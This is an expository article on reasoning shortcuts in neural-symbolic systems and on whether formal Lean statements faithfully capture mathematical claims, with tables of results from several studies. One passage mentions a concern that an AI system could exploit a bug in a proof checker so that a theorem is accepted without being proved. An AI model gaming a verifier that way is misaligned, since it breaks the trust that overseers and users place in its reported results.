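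Before researchers had a theory of reasoning shortcuts, a well-known result showed how easily they could overestimate what a system had learned about its symbols. In 2019 Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet, a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Their paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference. In one test, SATNet solved 63.2 per cent of new Sudoku puzzles from pictures of handwritten digits, apparently without anyone telling it which digit each picture showed.

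*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2020) found that the digit labels had leaked into training. SATNet outputs a whole grid, including the squares that were already filled in, and training compared all of it with the solution. The correct output for a filled square is the digit in the picture, so the network learned to read digits from this comparison.

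The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random starting points and the same 9,000 training puzzles, then hid the filled squares from the comparison:

| Version | Accuracy on new puzzles with the leak | Accuracy without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Digits given as symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits given as pictures | 11.9% | 0.0% |

SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku, but without the leak its network never learned to read the digits better than chance. Even with the leak, eight of the ten runs failed completely, so the average was far below the original 63.2 per cent.

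The final answers were wrong too, so this was not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, but it does show that a test of final answers can hide where the concepts came from. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) fixed the failure in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*. They first trained the network on the pictures without digit labels, and SATNet then reached full accuracy with no leak.

### Testing with new combinations

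Ordinary test sets usually contain the same kinds of case as the training data, so a system that uses a shortcut passes them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of harder tests. Its eight tasks include arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical patterns of coloured shapes, and driving decisions. Most come with a program that generates new combinations of concepts for testing. A separate tool, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts a task has without training a network.

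One of these tasks uses only some pairs of the digits from 0 to 4. In the version that Takemura and colleagues analyse, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. An extractor can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get all four sums right. On all 25 ordered pairs of these digits, it gets only eight sums right. It outputs 6 for 2 + 2, for example.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested both neural-symbolic systems and ordinary neural networks, and concluded that getting good concepts from either is "a far-from-solved problem". They chose the tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in practice, which Marconato and colleagues say is difficult to measure. But one of the tasks, BDD-OIA, uses driving pictures from real dashboard cameras, and networks trained on them do confuse pedestrians with red lights.

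### What do the remedies cost?

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If one extractor reads each picture separately, a single labelled picture of a 0 is enough to rule out the swap of 0 and 1. A network that processes a whole street scene can need many more labels, because it might learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misread others. BDD-OIA has 20 concepts, which would make about a million combinations if each were either present or absent, although some are impossible, such as a traffic light that is both red and green.

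Engineers can use that impossibility as a remedy. Adding the rule "a light is never both red and green" makes it harder for the network to output "red light" for a pedestrian standing near a green light. This takes little effort, but it needs an expert who knows which rule to add, and some tasks don't allow an extra rule. For example, making addition stricter would change what it means.

Training one extractor on several tasks at once has a similar effect, because a reading then has to give the right answer in all of them. For the data with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the number of readings that fit depends on what the labels contain:

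| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The sum and the product together do not rule out every incorrect reading, although Marconato and colleagues say they do. Multiplication ignores order just as addition does, so an extractor that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets both right. Adding the comparison removes these swaps. Engineers can easily choose a set of tasks that seems sufficient but isn't, so they should count the readings it leaves before relying on it.

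Adding an entropy term takes much less effort. It rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often over a batch of examples. This penalizes a network that never outputs "pedestrian", but it can't exclude the swap of 0 and 1, since the swapped extractor uses both values as often as the correct one does. Researchers have no proof that the term reduces the number of shortcuts.

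Renaming a network's learned concepts after training works if the network has only swapped them, but not if it has merged them. If the network has the same output for pedestrians and red lights, for example, no new name can separate the two.

Another approach changes how the network's output reaches the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) match each output to exactly one logical statement. On tasks with handwritten digits, they found significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods that pass on probabilities.

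### One labelled picture per concept

Prototypes offer some of the benefit of concept labels for much less work. Someone labels one or a few pictures of each concept, and the network turns each picture into a vector. The average of a concept's vectors is its prototype, and the network assigns each new picture to the concept with the nearest prototype. Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that this method can exclude as many shortcuts as full concept labels do, provided the pictures of each concept form a separate cluster.

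Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combined prototypes with a search through possible readings. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. Someone labels one picture of each concept, and the program makes altered copies of it.
2. For each training example, the program looks up combinations of concepts that give the right label. If two digits add up to 10, these are (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (9, 1).
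3. It scores each combination by how close the pictures are to the prototypes.
4. Training moves the network's readings towards the combinations with high scores.

The researchers compared this with an older method that searches without labelled pictures, and with a prototype method that needs a specially designed loss for each task. In the digit task, the training pairs were both even or both odd, and the test pairs mixed the two. In the Sudoku task, the system had to decide whether a completed 4 × 4 board was valid. The third task, Kand-Logic, involved patterns of coloured shapes. The figures are averages over ten runs:

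| Task | Method | Concepts correct (%) | Final answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, new kinds of pair | Search only | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| | Prototypes with special loss | 85.4 | 73.8 |
| | Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 93.0 |
| Sudoku boards | Search only | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| | Prototypes with special loss | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| | Soft-PNet | 98.6 | 89.8 |
| Coloured shapes | Prototypes with special loss | 91.5 | 83.8 |
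| | Soft-PNet | 90.3 | 81.6 |

The search-only results for Sudoku show how a system can give fairly good answers with bad concepts. The method judged about three-quarters of the boards correctly, but it identified the digits only slightly more accurately than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A valid board stays valid however its four digits are exchanged, so the validity labels fit all 24 ways of naming the digits equally well.

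The digit-sum results show how badly a system with wrong concepts can do when the cases change. Without labelled pictures, it got only one sum in twenty right. With one labelled picture of each digit, ten in all, it got most of them right. The difference between the two prototype methods is less certain, because the older one's results had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across runs.

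Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of Soft-PNet to see which mattered in Sudoku. Removing the labelled pictures reduced accuracy on boards from 89.8 to 59.9 per cent. They call this the most damaging change, but considering only one combination at a time reduced it more, to 50.6 per cent. So the system needs both the labelled pictures and a choice of readings to compare with them.

Prototypes are well suited to handwritten digits and simple shapes. There is reason to expect more difficulty with driving pictures, which Galván-López and colleagues leave to future work. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tried on BDD-OIA, which included concept labels and prototypes, prevented all shortcuts.

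### Systems that report doubtful concepts

If engineers can't remove every shortcut, the system might at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. A single extractor usually doesn't, because training makes it confident in whichever reading it has found. A method called bears trains several extractors and rewards them for finding different readings that all give the right labels. In the driving example, one extractor might output "red light" for pedestrians and another "pedestrian" for red lights, while both read green lights correctly. The average of their outputs is then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights.

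The reward for disagreement is important. If five extractors learned "they differ" separately, and each had an even chance of swapping 0 and 1, all five would agree in one case out of sixteen. So agreement alone doesn't prove the concepts are right.

In many systems, a single extractor cannot represent the same doubt, because the digits in an input are treated as independent to make the calculations faster. If the extractor gives each picture an equal chance of being 0 or 1, then for pictures of a 1 and a 0 it gives a probability of one quarter to each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Half of this probability goes to pairs of equal digits, which have the wrong label. To represent the doubt correctly, it should divide its probability between (1, 0) and (0, 1) only. An average of several extractors can do this, and so can NeSyDM, a newer method that fills in the concepts step by step.

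These methods don't correct any concepts, but they show people where to spend their effort. In experiments with bears, people who labelled the most uncertain concepts first needed fewer labels to remove the shortcuts. The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label concepts, in the worst case for every combination | Excludes any reading that conflicts with a label |
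| Several tasks | Labels for each task | Excludes readings that fail any of the tasks |
| Prototypes | As little as one labelled picture per concept | Can match full concept labels if each concept forms a separate cluster |
| Entropy | Very little | Discourages neglecting some concepts, with no guarantee |
| Ensembles such as bears | Training five to ten extractors | Leaves the shortcuts in place but shows which concepts are doubtful |

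### When the rules are learned too

So far the engineer has written the rules, but some systems learn them along with the concepts, which allows more kinds of mistake. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The system could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn the rule "yes if they differ". All its answers would be right, but it could not use these concepts to add 3 and 4. Researchers call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Labelling the concepts helps less here, because a system can read every digit correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

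Shortcuts also affect systems that learn by acting. In one simulated task, an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order before it reaches a door. It can swap the two concepts and still complete the task every time. The mistake would matter only in a later task that needed the pickaxe alone.

### Right concepts and wrong answers

Correct concepts don't guarantee correct answers to new problems either. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested whether a system that has learned to recognise symbols can also combine them in new ways. They used pictures of number puzzles to train two systems based on Logic Tensor Networks. The first, which they call "grounding-only", went from the picture to the finished puzzle in one step. The second revised its answer repeatedly and was corrected at every step during training. Both recognised about 95 per cent of the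 digits they had trained on.

| Test | One-step system | Step-by-step system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules, digits 5 to 9 after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe report overall accuracies of 11.3 and 51.2 per cent, and conclude that grounding is necessary for this kind of generalisation but not sufficient. The results fit the claim that grounding is not sufficient. But the one-step system also trained on finished puzzles, so it did not learn recognition alone, and the two systems differ in design as well as in training. The test sets were also small, with 50 puzzles each in the comparisons for which they give numbers. The experiment is better evidence for the value of reasoning in steps than for a general law about grounding.

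The first row also casts doubt on how much grounding was necessary. Both systems had close to zero accuracy at naming the digits from 5 to 9, yet the step-by-step system solved 31 of the 50 puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that its vectors for a 7 and an 8 were far apart, so it could tell that the digits were different without knowing which was which. That is enough for a rule that requires all the digits in a row to differ. A puzzle that also required the row to add up to a certain number would reveal that the system could not identify the digits.

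## When does a formal guarantee miss what people meant?

Suppose engineers write the control program for a self-driving vehicle and prove that it obeys the rule "the vehicle always stops for a pedestrian". In logical notation, the rule is:

*For every time t, if Pedestrian(t), then Brake(t).*

A neural network computes *Pedestrian* from the camera image. The proof therefore covers the moments when the network outputs "pedestrian", which may not include every moment when someone is in the road. A vehicle whose network never output "pedestrian" would always satisfy the rule. Similarly, if the network fails to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, *Pedestrian(t)* is false and the vehicle can drive on without breaking the rule.

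The proof is still useful because it rules out faults in the control program, such as ignoring a detected pedestrian during a lane change. The engineers then only have to measure how often the network misses a pedestrian. If tests show that it misses one in 10,000, they can conclude that the vehicle will brake for the other 9,999, at least in conditions like those of the tests.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss a common design of this kind, called a shield, in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. A shield is a separate layer that checks each action a network proposes and blocks or repairs any that would break a formal rule. It enforces the rule, whereas a penalty during training only encourages the network to follow it. But Marra and colleagues point out that the shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

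### Shared meaning between networks and rules

A formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal rules capture the user's requirement and the system uses each symbol with the meaning the rules assume. The paper, which grew out of a workshop in October 2026, treats this dependence as one of the two main challenges for neural-symbolic systems, along with the amount of computation they require.

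Marra and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a network that receives the numbers 0.7 and 0.2 as probabilities. If they are the probabilities of two independent events, the probability that both happen is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. An ordinary network can learn to output some other number, such as 0.5. Engineers can force the output to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability must, but 0.5 meets that constraint even though the network has not treated its inputs as probabilities. An output of 0.5 would be wrong even if the events were connected, because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one does.

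In another example, a system is given three pictures of handwritten digits and trained only to make its readings of the first two add up to its reading of the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every picture as 0. A formal check of the rule would find no violations, since 0 + 0 = 0. As with other reasoning shortcuts, the system would be satisfying a correct rule with the wrong concepts.

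Feedback on the system's behaviour doesn't reliably fix this. People can reward the answers they prefer, as chatbot developers do, but Marra and colleagues note that such rewards don't necessarily give the symbols inside the system their intended meanings. Letting people inspect and correct the system's concepts is more direct, but it works only with concepts that people can understand.

### A provable theorem that says too little

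The first condition can fail even when no neural network interprets the symbols, because somebody has to translate the requirement into logic. Language models now do much of this translation, called autoformalization, and most evidence about it comes from mathematics. There, the models usually translate into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, and the Mathlib library supplies definitions and theorems that people have reviewed.

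A problem from an American school competition in 2000 shows what can go wrong. *A*, *M* and *C* are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 12, and the task is to find the maximum value of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC*. The answer is 112, which comes from making all three numbers 4, since 64 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 112. miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems for testing theorem provers, had this formal version:

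*For all natural numbers a, m and c, if a + m + c = 12, then amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112.*

This is true, and a program can prove it. But it means only that the value never exceeds 112, not that it ever reaches 112. Putting other numbers in place of 112 makes the difference clear:

| Number | "The value never exceeds it" | "It is the maximum value" |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | false | false |
| 112 | true | true |
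| 200 | true | false |

Someone who wrongly believed that the maximum was 200 could write the same formal statement with 200 in place of 112 and prove it. A faithful translation must add that some choice of *a*, *m* and *c* gives exactly 112. The original version leaves out part of the intended meaning, as an ontology's axioms do when they allow unintended models.

Subtraction causes a less visible problem. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "for every natural number *n*, (*n* − 5) + 5 ≥ 5" is false in ordinary arithmetic, where it means that every natural number is at least 5. But it is provable in Lean, because when *n* is less than 5, *n* − 5 is 0 and the left side is 5.

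Trying to prove a statement exposes some mistranslations. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and nobody can prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The formal version must also require the set to be nonempty, because a function on an empty set has no values.

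A failed proof may alert the translator that a formal statement is too strong, but a statement that is too weak gives no such warning because it is usually easier to prove than the intended one. In 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 from a collection of Paul Erdős's questions. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

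### How often do translations go wrong?

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their formal versions. They found mismatches in more than half, and errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable as written. One of these used Mathlib's function for a cube root, which differs from the school definition for negative numbers. They proved that the resulting statement had a counterexample.

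They also tested the whole process, with one program translating each problem and another proving the result. With the best pair of programs, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 per cent of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2 per cent when the researchers gave no credit for problems that had become far too easy. On a corrected version of the problems, the two scores were 74.2 and 69.7 per cent, so much of the gap came from faults in the problem set.

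Earlier work overestimated how well programs translate, partly because language models judged the translations. The automated judge reported that a translator called Herald succeeded on about 97 per cent of problems, while human experts accepted about 66 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, since Herald made 128 attempts at each problem and the experts looked only at the first one that compiled. The judge could also be too strict. It accepted 58.6 per cent of translations by another program, Kimina, which made a single attempt at each test problem, while the experts accepted 88.1 per cent.

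Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem sets, including miniF2F. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most point to a possible trap, such as a subtraction that might stop at zero, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so this is not a count of errors. The checks could certify a fault in 398 cases. Half of those came from one problem set that assumed statements as axioms, which lets a prover "prove" a statement by citing it.

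More recent translators still make many mistakes. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. Their own system produced valid Lean code for 87.2 per cent, but only 57.7 per cent also passed a test of meaning, which required two language models from different families to agree that the translation was faithful. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this test rejects some good translations. Most of the system's success in producing valid code came from letting it see Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning, since the messages help a system write valid code whether or not it matches what the user asked for.

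People can also misread what a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

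### Checking a translation

A program can try to prove that a new formal statement is equivalent to a correct one, but usually nobody has written a correct one. A common alternative is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide errors, because the second translation may make a faulty statement sound like the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a third translation, back into logic, so that a program can test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Translations that failed this test showed between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed.

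Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine language models with two mechanical checks:

- **A numerical check** evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. It catches a wrong sign, but it can miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated points.
- **A vacuity check** replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

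They added the vacuity check after a language model judged a translated formula faithful, and a later review of the proof found that its assumptions could not all be true. The table compares the whole method with single language models on three sets of statements. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the percentage of correct statements that the method flagged as doubtful.

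| Method | Special functions | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8 / 45.1 | 1.9 / 38.4 | 9.2 / 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7 / 17.6 | 4.4 / 11.4 | 14.8 / 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0 / 12.1 | 9.2 / 3.3 | 21.4 / 0.6 |

The combined method makes fewer serious mistakes but raises many false alarms. This is often preferable because, as *Fyan* (2026) points out, a false alarm requires another round of translation, whereas a missed error goes unnoticed into every later proof that uses the statement. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

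The labels behind these percentages can also be wrong. Experts who reviewed the statements flagged by Mei and Douglas's method found 61 defects among those that Beyond Compilation had labelled correct. A verdict may also depend on context, since a textbook can state once, many pages earlier, that all its rings are commutative. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore match individual phrases of the two versions and record the assumptions behind each match, so a reviewer can see where a disagreement lies.

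### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Within a day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the proof and the statement were correct.

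Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote one of these two after AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

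To confirm what the proof was a proof of, people had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. For every complex number *s*, it says that the real part of *s* is ½ if:

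- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, and
- *s* is not 1.

The second condition is essential, because ζ is zero at every negative even number. Without it, −2 would be a counterexample.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the history of the third condition, which excludes 1, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Mathematicians give ζ no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* proves in Lean that the versions with and without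 it are equivalent.

Alpöge's files could still have used the right words with different definitions. Members of the Lean community therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the release matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

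The evidence that ζ itself is defined correctly comes from the experts' review and from the theorems proved about it in Mathlib, such as the theorem that it is zero at the negative even numbers. Loeffler and Stoll also used the wider theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. A seriously mistaken definition would probably have made some of these results unprovable.

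The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, where the exact wording matters more. The statement covers zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is relatively easy to check because it is short and uses a familiar function. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and as of 12 November Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. Xena considers the proof itself the best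 evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for a complete list, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false. The same argument would be weak for the competition problem, where the formal statement could contain a wrong number and still be provable.

### Does mathematics need grounding?

An Anthropic model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, the company announced in September 2026. This result would be hard to explain if symbols had to connect to the senses before a machine could use them well. The theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). By comparison, Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years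 of combined work.

The success doesn't prove that text alone is enough for a machine to learn mathematics, because developers also train many language models on pictures and human feedback. But the task doesn't require a camera. Putnam's permutations help explain why, because they preserve every theorem about numbers, so a mathematician loses nothing if other objects replace the numbers. The number 2 only has to come after 1 and before 3, and add and multiply correctly. Reference matters much more in driving, where it would be a serious problem if "pedestrian" came to stand for lamp posts.

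Mathematics also has an unusually good source of correction. When a system writes an invalid step, the kernel rejects it at once, and the system can try again. A vehicle has no equivalent check for missed pedestrians, because any device that could spot them would already be used as the detector.

Verified software lies between these cases. Many of its symbols refer to things inside the computer, such as files and memory, which a program can read without recognising anything in a picture. Even so, Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the team that verified seL4, an operating system core, had to revise the formal specification many times to match the system's intended behaviour.

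The same theorem can also need grounding for one purpose but not for another. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can "blow up", or become infinite, under certain external forces. This result is true of the equations however real water behaves. Engineers who want to apply it to water in a pipe also need measurements of how closely the equations describe that water, especially near the point where a solution blows up.
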